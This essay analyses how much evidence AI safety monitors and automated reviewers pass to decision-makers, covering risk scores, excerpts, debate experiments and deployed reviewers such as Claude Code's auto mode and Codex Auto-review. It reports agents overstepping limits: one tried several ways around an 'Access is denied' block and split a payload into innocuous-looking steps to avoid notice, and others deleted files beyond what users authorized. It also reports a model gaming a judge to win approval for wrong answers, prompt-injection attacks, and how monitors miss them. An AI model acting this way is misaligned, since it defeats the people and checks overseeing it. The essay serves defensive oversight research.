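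A single risk score can do this job only if three conditions hold. The score must be a calibrated probability that takes account of all the evidence. There must be only one yes-or-no question to decide, so that one number determines the whole list. And the decision-maker must have no relevant information that the monitor lacked.

A monitor's risk scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding what to block. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that gives every action a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

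When all three conditions hold, there is no informational reason to send the record. In each of the next three examples, one of the last two conditions fails.

### One score for two dangers

Suppose a monitor gives an agent's next step a risk score of 0.6. In half of the cases with this score, the agent has a 60% chance of leaking customer data. In the other half, it has a 60% chance of deleting files the firm needs. Either accident costs the firm 100. Cutting off the agent's network access prevents only the leak, and backing up the files protects only against the deletion. Each precaution costs 10.

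| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 |
| Cut network access | 40 |
| Back up the files | 40 |
| Do both | 20 |
| Read the evidence and choose the right one | 10 |

A decision-maker who sees only a risk score can't tell which of two problems it reflects, so they should respond to both, which takes twice as much work as the right response alone. Sometimes they can't do both. For example, a leak may call for stopping the agent immediately, but stopping it halfway through a database change could leave the database unusable.

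Separate scores for each danger, like the category scores OpenAI's moderation model already reports, solve this example but not the general problem. Eight dangers that can occur in any combination make 256 possible states, so Blackwell's list would need 255 separate numbers. Eight scores leave out how likely the dangers are to occur together, such as how likely the agent is to copy the files to an outside server and then delete the originals.

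### Two monitors and one log line

Now suppose that two monitors examine the same action, which had a 0.5 chance of being dangerous before either looked. Each reports 0.8. If their errors are independent, meaning that one monitor's mistakes are no guide to the other's, the decision-maker can use the rule for combining experiments in Blackwell's 1951 paper, which is to multiply the probabilities for each state and rescale them to add up to one:

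(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

But if both monitors reacted to the same line in the log and read it the same way, the second report adds nothing and the answer is still 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the decision-maker should block in the first case and allow in the second, even though the two reports look the same in both cases.

The decision-maker also needs to know what probability of danger each monitor assumed before seeing the evidence. If both started at 0.1, each 0.8 reflects much stronger evidence, and two independent reports of 0.8 combine to a probability of 0.993.

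Whether monitors rely on the same evidence also affects which one a developer should add. Suppose the first monitor has reported 0.8 and the developer can add one of two others. One is just as accurate as the first but reads the same log line. The other is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If the weaker monitor also flags the action, the combined probability rises to 0.903, just over the threshold, while a flag from the more accurate one leaves it at 0.8 because it adds no new evidence.

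*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) identifies when one source is better than another regardless of what else the decision-maker can see. Every observation from the better source must either reveal the true state or determine what the other source would have reported. A more accurate monitor doesn't necessarily meet this condition, but the full record meets it when compared with a score, as long as the monitor always gives the same record the same score. The record's advantage therefore doesn't depend on how many other monitors are running or how much they overlap.

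### An action the user had authorized

In the third example, an agent proposes to delete a folder of customer files, and the monitor gives a score of 0.7. The decision-maker, a manager, knows that the user authorized the deletion. Suppose users have authorized 80% of harmless deletions like this one but only 8% of dangerous ones. Authorization then divides the odds of danger by ten.

If the monitor's score did not account for the authorization, the odds fall from 7:3 to 7:30, a probability of 0.19. If it did, the probability is still 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the manager should allow the deletion in the first case and block it in the second, but cannot tell from the score which case applies. A manager who always applies the discount will sometimes count the authorization twice and let dangerous deletions through, while one who never applies it will block work that users have asked for.

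The session record would show whether the monitor's input included the user's approval and how the user worded it. A user who wrote "clear out the old test data" may not have meant a folder of live customer files, but a manager who knows only that the user approved something could easily assume the approval covered this deletion.

A designer could fix these failures by adding fields to the report for the type of danger, the log lines behind the score, and whether the monitor took an authorization into account. The argument for showing the full record is strongest for failures the designer did not foresee, because the report will have no field for them. It is weaker for a system that handles one narrow task, such as paying invoices, because a designer can list most of what matters in advance.

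### The cost of a bare verdict

Each step of processing, from record to summary to score to verdict, can lose information but can't add any. The loss is easiest to measure in the last step, from score to verdict. Suppose the monitor gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, and the scores are normally distributed around an unknown mean. A decision-maker wants to estimate the mean, perhaps to find out whether the agent has become riskier since its last update.

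Fisher information is the standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If the readings have standard deviation σ, n full readings contain n/σ² of it. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) proves that n yes-or-no messages, one per reading, contain at most 2n/(πσ²). Reducing each reading to a yes or no therefore keeps at most 2/π of the information, about 64%, so the decision-maker needs at least 57% more readings to reach the same precision.

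Keeping 64% requires a cut exactly at the mean. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, give the formula for a cut x standard deviations away:

share kept = φ(x)² / (Φ(x) × (1 − Φ(x)))

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of readings below x.

| Position of the cut | Share of information kept |
|---|---|
| At the mean | 64% |
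| 1 standard deviation away | 44% |
| 2 standard deviations away | 13% |
| 2.33 standard deviations away | 7% |

The last row matters most for oversight, because a cut 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of readings. At that setting, a decision-maker would need about 1,400 verdicts to learn as much about the agent's average riskiness as from 100 full readings. Moving the cut towards the mean would help, and Kipnis and Duchi show that one well-chosen adjustment gets each verdict close to 64% as informative as a full reading. But a monitor that blocks the actions it flags would then block about half of them.

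These figures apply to learning about an agent over many actions. For a single action and a fixed threshold, a yes-or-no verdict may lose nothing. Over many actions, a monitor could avoid almost all of the loss without sending the record, either by reporting the average of its readings or by logging its scores alongside its verdicts.

### The Columbia briefing

Summaries can also lose information as they move up an organization, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents. Foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch, and engineers assessed the damage while the crew was in orbit. One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the test, so the engineers were applying their damage model to an object 640 times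 larger than those it was based on. (Later analysis lowered the figure to 400.) The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but mission managers heard a three-minute version. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing the crew. The Board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that lives were at risk. Still, the slide did include the crucial number, so showing people a fact does not guarantee that they will notice it. Managers had also refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, and the Board describes a meeting leader rushing towards a reassuring conclusion, so a fuller briefing might not have changed the decision.

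### Testing the argument on real readers

Real readers take time and make mistakes, so the theorem can't settle the question for them, but an experiment could. Researchers would take cases where they know whether the action was dangerous and randomly assign each reviewer to see either the score alone or the score with the full record. They would then compare the two groups' false positive and false negative rates. Blackwell's 1953 paper shows that these rates are enough to compare sources when there are only two possible states, here dangerous or not. Experiments with radiologists have used similar designs.

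In the earlier example, 90 of the 1,089 flagged actions were dangerous. Suppose reviewers who read the record release 70% of the harmless actions, or about 699, and 10% of the dangerous ones, or 9. Ignoring the reviewers' time, reading is worthwhile only if one missed danger does less harm than about 78 wrongful blocks. If the reviewers release just 2% of the dangerous actions, the figure rises to about 390. An oversight team that knows how much harm each kind of error does could use such results to decide whether to send the record.

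Other measurements would show why the record helps or doesn't. If reviewers overturn correct scores about as often as incorrect ones, reading the record is adding noise to their decisions. Asking reviewers how likely each action is to be dangerous would show whether they overreact to the evidence. For example, they are overreacting if only 70% of the actions they call 90% likely to be dangerous are dangerous, and the share among all actions is much lower than 70%. Overreaction would be more serious than underreaction, because it can lead reviewers to worse decisions than they would make without the evidence. Timing the reviews, and repeating them with a strict time limit, would show whether the record still helps under a realistic workload.

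Testing whether attackers adapt takes longer. Researchers would need to let attackers try repeatedly against reviewers who see the full record and reviewers who see only the score, telling them after each attempt whether the action got through. If the error rate with the full record starts lower but rises above the error rate with only the score, attackers are learning to write records that mislead people, and a single round of testing would have favoured the wrong design.

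## The case for passing selected evidence

Most of a session record has no bearing on whether a particular action is dangerous. To judge the electrician's invoice, the bookkeeper needs the white line, the new account number and perhaps the firm's earlier payments, but not the rest of the agent's search through the inbox. The middle position is that the monitor should send only these items along with the score.

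A small selection of the evidence can work nearly as well as all of it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a language model to find errors in answers that other models had written from source passages. The model found 92.7% of the errors when it saw the whole source, and 90.8% when it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. However, false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. False complaints nearly tripled when they removed those sentences and gave the model the rest.

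Irrelevant material can be worse than none. In a related test, the model made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer when given no source, 7.5 when given the right source, and 20.9 when given an unrelated document of the same length. The errors in this test were factual mistakes in short answers, and nobody was trying to hide them, so selecting evidence from an agent's log may be harder.

### Separate scores and ranges

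The smallest addition to a single score is a separate score for each kind of harm. The designer lists the harms and sets a threshold for each, and the monitor scores them separately. If a missed danger is k times as bad as a wrongful block, the decision-maker should block when the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 1% for a data leak that is 99 times as bad and 20% for a spam post that is 4 times as bad. At a calibrated score of 0.1, the decision-maker should therefore block a possible leak but allow possible spam.

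Adding more scores produces more false flags. With eight categories and a false positive rate of 1% in each, 7.7% of harmless actions get at least one flag if the errors are independent.

A second option is to report a range with the score, such as the spread across several monitors. Five monitors might return 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, or all five might return 0.6, and the average is 0.6 either way. If the decision-maker can only allow or block, and the average is a calibrated probability, the spread shouldn't change the decision. The spread matters when they can also investigate further, because wide disagreement suggests that part of the record is ambiguous, and a person might be able to resolve the ambiguity. Close agreement is less reassuring than it looks if all five monitors tend to miss the same things.

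### Excerpts checked against the log

A verbatim excerpt shows what the monitor reacted to, but language models sometimes misquote. Software can catch this:

1. The monitor returns each quotation with the number of the step it came from.
2. Software searches that step of the log for exactly those characters.
3. If they are there, the software marks the quotation as verified. If not, it removes the quotation or marks it as unverified.
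4. The decision-maker sees the verified quotations next to the score.

In a stricter version, the monitor returns only a position in the log, and software copies the text from that position, so the monitor can't alter it.

Neither version proves that a quotation is fair. The words "delete the backups" pass the check even if the full phrase in the log is "never delete the backups", so the software should include some text on either side, as SkillGate does with its 500-character margins.

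Having to cite evidence may also make a monitor more careful. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

### Evidence on request and full review of doubtful cases

The monitor can send links to the relevant steps instead of excerpts. A bookkeeper then needs to open the email only if they don't recognize the electrician's new account. This saves reading time, but a reviewer in a hurry may never open a link and so decide from the score alone.

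The fifth device uses two thresholds. The decision-maker allows cases below the lower one, blocks cases above the upper one, and sends the rest for review of the full record. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code has a related two-stage design, and researchers have tested a similar division of work in fact-checking.

The costs of each outcome determine where the thresholds should go. Suppose a review costs r, a wrongful block costs B, a missed danger costs M, and reviewers never make mistakes. At a probability of danger p, allowing costs p × M on average and blocking costs (1 − p) × B. Review is the cheapest option when

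r/M < p < 1 − r/B

If a review takes five minutes, a wrongful block wastes an hour, and a missed danger is as bad as ten lost hours, review is worthwhile when the probability of danger is between 0.8% and 92%. The "uncertain middle" can therefore start very low. The range narrows if reviewers make mistakes.

Nobody reviews a dangerous action that the monitor confidently scores as safe. Spot checks of low scores can easily miss such actions. In the earlier example, 10 dangerous actions were hidden among 98,911 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

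### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the full conversation after a session ends, including the user's and developer's messages, the agent's replies and reasoning, its tool calls, and their results. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity level. People review only the conversations that look problematic, which OpenAI says limits how much staff have to read of their colleagues' work.

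In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them. Many of these conversations came from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

A single excerpt may not be enough. In one case, an agent that met an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction before eventually switching to a permitted approach. It split the construction of a payload into small steps so that none looked obviously problematic, and a reviewer who saw only one of them could easily have dismissed the alarm. OpenAI's investigation also found that the wording of the developer's prompt had encouraged the behaviour. Changing the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but didn't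 end them.

OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how many incidents the monitor misses. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. Less than 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored, but 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000, twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

Anthropic also selects evidence within each user's record. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company watches for misuse when Claude operates a computer for a customer.

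| Level | Contents | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction summary | One prompt and reply, cut from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred | The model that writes the next summary |
| Usage summary | A report on up to hundreds of interactions, usually by one user, with a harm tier and citations to representative interactions | A human reviewer |
| Original prompts | The cited prompts and a random sample of others | The same reviewer, if the usage summary suggests a violation |

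The harm tier determines which reports go to people. The usage summary can reveal harm that scores for individual interactions miss. A single request to click a button could be ordinary website testing, but thousands of such clicks on advertisements may be fraud. Written summaries also allowed the monitor to flag harms that its instructions hadn't specifically covered, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

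Anthropic staff compared a sample of interaction summaries with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. At that 98% rate, a usage summary covering 300 interactions would include about six whose summaries left out something important. The quality of usage summaries was harder to measure, but Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice.

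### Judging from quotations alone

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people and AI models can judge answers from verified quotations. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. In each debate, two models that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked each quotation that matched it exactly. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time.

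| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| One adviser with quotations | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposed debaters with quotations | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 93% | about 89%, from an earlier study |

When two debaters chose the quotations, people scored about as well as readers of the full story had in the earlier study, though Khan and colleagues expected full-story readers to score above 89% on their selection of questions. Model judges still scored well below their own full-story result.

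The experiment also supports sending doubtful cases for further review. Khan and colleagues found that, in debates where the judge asked no questions, human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were correct. That implies about 77% of the rest were correct. Model judges were overconfident, so using confidence to choose which cases to review would work less well for them.

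Later results are more mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that judges who saw a debate with checked extracts from an article did better than judges who saw none of the article, but no better than judges who saw all of it. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly.

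In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people debates about unfamiliar scientific topics, without hidden source texts. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. When AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

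Training models to debate can help too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Training a critic alongside it largely prevented this, but only with a word limit. In early runs without the limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

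### What happens when monitors must supply evidence

Asking a monitor for quotations can change its verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI models with a harmless response to the same kind of task. One prompt asked the monitor only for a yes or no, while the other also asked for exact quotations, a category and a severity level.

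| Monitor | False negative rate: yes or no | False negative rate: with evidence | False positive rate: yes or no | False positive rate: with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

With the evidence prompt, all four monitors missed less misbehaviour, but three raised many more false alarms. The average of the two error rates rose for those three and fell for Qwen3-14B. The effect also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. For attempts to game a task's specification, Gemini's false negative rate fell from 21% to 5%, while its false positive rate rose from 55% to 75%. For flattery and biased reasoning, DeepSeek's false negative rate rose slightly, from 33% to 37%, perhaps because such faults are spread through a response and hard to quote.

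If Gemini's rates held for the 100,000 actions in the earlier example, it would catch 8 more of the 100 dangerous actions but raise about 22,000 more false flags. Real false positive rates may be lower, because the test's harmless responses were answers to tasks chosen or altered to provoke misbehaviour.

These results seem to conflict with the benefit that Kumar and colleagues found from requiring citations, possibly because their model had to cite a source sentence for each complaint. The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* only had to quote the suspect response, and almost any response contains something quotable. The evidence prompt also changed several things at once, so quoting may not have caused the results. A designer could avoid the problem by having the monitor settle on its score before choosing excerpts.

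Extra detail can also lead to worse results. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers after a report from a judge, then measured how many more of the user's requirements the answers met. A score from 1 to 5 brought a gain of 3.6 percentage points. Written comments brought 5.9, the same as simply telling the model to revise. A list of the requirements that the judge thought had failed brought only 1.3. The judge's list wrongly included 60% of the requirements that the answers already met. A perfect list, produced by a checking program, brought 7.4.

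### Misleading selections

A dishonest adviser can mislead with accurate quotations. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of cases with one adviser and in 12% of debates. In 74% of the single-adviser errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the adviser was hiding it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues.

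A monitor isn't normally assigned to defend the wrong answer, so the danger is probably smaller in oversight. But a monitor that has misread a case will tend to choose excerpts that fit its misreading. Decision-makers who want more evidence should therefore get it directly from the log, not through the monitor.

The monitor's commentary can mislead people even when the facts are right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. In most of the debates, one side's arguments used tactics such as jargon, padding or fallacies, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. Verdicts shifted towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six test models, so the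 average attempt might have a smaller effect.

Sending quotations without commentary removes some of this influence. When Khan and colleagues used a model as the judge, it was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone.

A second selector could look for evidence against the alarm, as an opposing debater does. This helps, but in 67% of the wrong judgements in debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. The random sample in Anthropic's system offers a different protection because the monitor doesn't choose it, but it works well only for frequent misconduct. A random sample of 20 from a user's 300 prompts has about a 65% chance of including at least one harmful prompt if 15 are harmful, but only about a 19% chance if 3 are.

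### Excerpts that carry planted text

The most useful excerpt is sometimes the attack itself, like the white line in the invoice. Checking quotations against the log doesn't help, since a match only confirms that the planted text was copied exactly. Paraphrasing isn't safe either, for the reason Willison gave. Anthropic keeps its summarizer's exact prompt secret to make the summarizer harder to attack.

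A system can send different reports to different readers. A decision-making model would get the scores, flags and step numbers, while software would copy the excerpts to a screen that only a person sees. People can still be misled by persuasive text, but they are unlikely to obey an instruction addressed to AI assistants.

If a model has to read the excerpts, the designer can let it block or escalate an action but not release one that the monitor has flagged. Planting an instruction such as "approve this payment" in the excerpts then gains the attacker nothing, although text written to look alarming could still hold up legitimate work. Because the model can't clear false alarms, people would still have to review every flag.

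## Does hiding evidence make automated reviewers more reliable?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each use a language model to approve or block what their agents do, and each gives that reviewer a different amount of evidence. The reviewer both monitors the action and decides whether to allow it, without a person's involvement. Its error rates are therefore directly relevant to how much of the record a language model should read when it makes the decision.

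### What three deployed reviewers read

Google's reviewer receives the least information. Google's Chrome browser includes an agent that can shop and fill in forms. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action before the browser carries it out. The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. Parker concedes that the Critic has less context than the agent, but adds that its task, deciding whether the action serves the user's stated goal, is also simpler.

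Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature that reads the most. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives a compact transcript, including tool outputs and the updates the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

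| | User Alignment Critic | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's side | Stated goal | Messages | Messages |
| Proposed action | Metadata | Full tool call | Full request |
| Agent's own text | No | No | Visible updates |
| Tool outputs or web pages | No | No | Relevant outputs |
| What goes back to the agent | Approval, or a veto with feedback | Permission, or a block with a reason | Approval, or a denial with a reason |
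| After repeated refusals | Control can return to the user | Stops after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

All three give the agent their reasons so that it can try something safer. A free-text reason is less dangerous here than in a report to a protected decision-maker, because the agent has already read whatever the reviewer read.

The reviewers also cover different actions. Auto-review checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without a check. Chrome's Critic checks every action, but Parker gives no error rates for it, so the example shows only that a company can build a product this way.

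### Auto mode reads the evidence twice

Anthropic built auto mode's classifier in two stages:

1. The model reads the user's messages and the tool calls, then answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead. If it is yes, the model reads the same evidence again and reasons about it before answering. Only this second answer can block the action.

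Anthropic tested this on ordinary tool calls by its own staff, synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. In those 52 cases, the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, for example by deleting shared copies of code after a vague request to tidy up.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
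| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch overeager actions that the first stage missed, and it may release some that the first stage caught. It is still worth having because these rates imply that it releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but only about 11% of the overeager ones.

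In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch about 93 dangerous actions and block 8,490 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch 83 and block 400. About one block in six would be correct, compared with one in 92 for the first stage alone. Adding the second stage is worthwhile if each additional missed danger does less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. That is not obviously true, because a wrongful block usually makes the agent retry only once, while a missed danger could be a deleted database. But the first stage alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions, so a harmless session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, and users might turn the reviewer off.

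A second stage that received only the first stage's "yes" couldn't have separated these cases. This is good evidence against passing a bare flag to a model that has to decide whether the flag is right. It is weaker evidence about how much of the record to pass, because both stages read the same filtered record, and the second stage also has different instructions and time to reason.

The 17% is also imprecise. It corresponds to 9 of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

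In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a weak sign of consent as sufficient. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. The classifier already had the user's words and inferred too much from them, so it isn't clear that more evidence would have helped.

### What Anthropic's comparison of inputs found

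Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less input. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse on the overeager cases. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because its input didn't include their requests.

This is the most direct support from a deployed system for hiding part of the record. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its action favourably, for example by writing that the user has already approved something when the user hasn't. However, Anthropic published no figures for the comparison. It also added the agent's text and the tool results together, so the harm could have come from persuasion, length, or only one of the two additions.

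Ball's model suggested giving an easily faked account a low weight instead of discarding it. A developer can ask a language model to be sceptical of the agent's explanation, but can't reliably fix the weight it gives that explanation at, say, 0.5. Leaving the explanation out may therefore be the practical alternative.

Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out tool results loses provenance, the record of where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up. With the electrician's invoice, it couldn't determine whether the account number came from the firm's records or the email, or was made up. Anthropic accepts this loss to keep planted instructions away from the classifier. Software could recover some of the provenance without passing on any of the text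 by labelling each value with the step it came from, much as CaMeL does.

Provenance matters most when a request leaves the target unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier.

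The results for the other 160 actions are more worrying. The classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so users couldn't treat a block as a sign of danger. A different threshold couldn't fix that. The missing tool results may explain this, but Ji and colleagues didn't test the classifier with them. A careful person might also struggle with these requests, which were chosen for their ambiguity.

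### More context, fewer misses

By August 2026, Anthropic was giving the classifier more information. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public, whether it held unsaved work, and which data could go where.

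Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Apollo had never shared. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This is compatible with the earlier comparison, in which more evidence made the classifier worse, because the two kinds of evidence differ in who controls them. The agent writes its own explanations, and strangers can write what appears in tool results. But ordinary software looks up whether a repository is public, and no wording in the session changes the answer. A designer could therefore choose what a reviewer reads based on who could have written it, and treat length as a separate problem.

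The test doesn't show that context alone caused the improvement, because Anthropic changed the classifier's rules at the same time. Anthropic also didn't report whether the new version blocked more harmless actions. A stricter classifier would miss fewer attacks even if it were no better at telling them apart from harmless actions.

### How Auto-review performs with tool outputs

Auto-review reads tool outputs, yet it does not perform badly on OpenAI's own tests (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). This suggests that reading tool outputs does not by itself make a reviewer unreliable.

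| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| All real actions, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% went ahead |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three attack categories | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% denied |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of monitors | 96.1% had at least one action denied |

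The three attack categories are running code from elsewhere, stealing secrets and uploading data. The lower figure for all categories also includes deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues think Auto-review let most of those cases through because they weren't serious enough to block.

They also report that in a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox and Auto-review denied 7. The agent found a safer approach in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Without Auto-review, all 720 would have interrupted somebody.

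Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but we can infer very little from this gap about whether Auto-review's extra evidence helps, because OpenAI made up its cases while Anthropic collected real ones. Auto mode's own miss rate is 5.7% on synthetic data leaks, 7% on Apollo's attacks, 11% on dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, 17% on real overeager actions and 70.3% on ambiguous requests. Some of this variation comes from changes to the classifier between tests, but most of it probably comes from the cases.

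People and automated systems testing Auto-review for weaknesses also misled it into approving commands it should have referred to the user, which is the kind of failure the case for hiding evidence would predict. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how often this happened or whether tool outputs were responsible.

### The prompt injection test

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against the same attacks. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. An attack succeeded if the agent took a step that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data.

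| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with its own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

The difference between the 0% attack success rate with auto mode and the 5.83% rate with auto-review is weak evidence that reading less makes a reviewer more reliable, because the models differed in how well they resisted attacks without a reviewer. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 137 times out of 720 without a reviewer and 42 times with auto-review, a reduction of about 69%, even though auto-review read tool outputs that could contain planted text.

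The test shows a large difference between the agents and a substantial benefit from Auto-review, but it can't measure how well auto mode's classifier resists attacks. The classifier might not even have caused the fall from 0.09% to zero, because auto mode also has a separate probe that, unlike the classifier, reads tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious ones. To compare the reviewers, Trajectory Labs would have needed to test both with the same agent, preferably GPT-5.6 Sol, which complied with attacks often enough for a difference to show.

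With no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, there are in effect only 72 independent attempts, and the rate could be as high as about 4%.

The test setup also makes the products harder to compare. The attacks originally targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop some attacks that arrive through third-party software.

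### Does a longer record make judgement worse?

Anthropic's other explanation for the harm from extra evidence was length, which researchers have tested more thoroughly than persuasion. Longer inputs can severely weaken small safety classifiers. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifiers on the result. On average, the share of harmful passages they caught fell from 76% when the text totaled about 250 words to 25% when it totaled about 33,000. Their accuracy on harmless text barely changed, so the padding mainly made them miss harmful passages.

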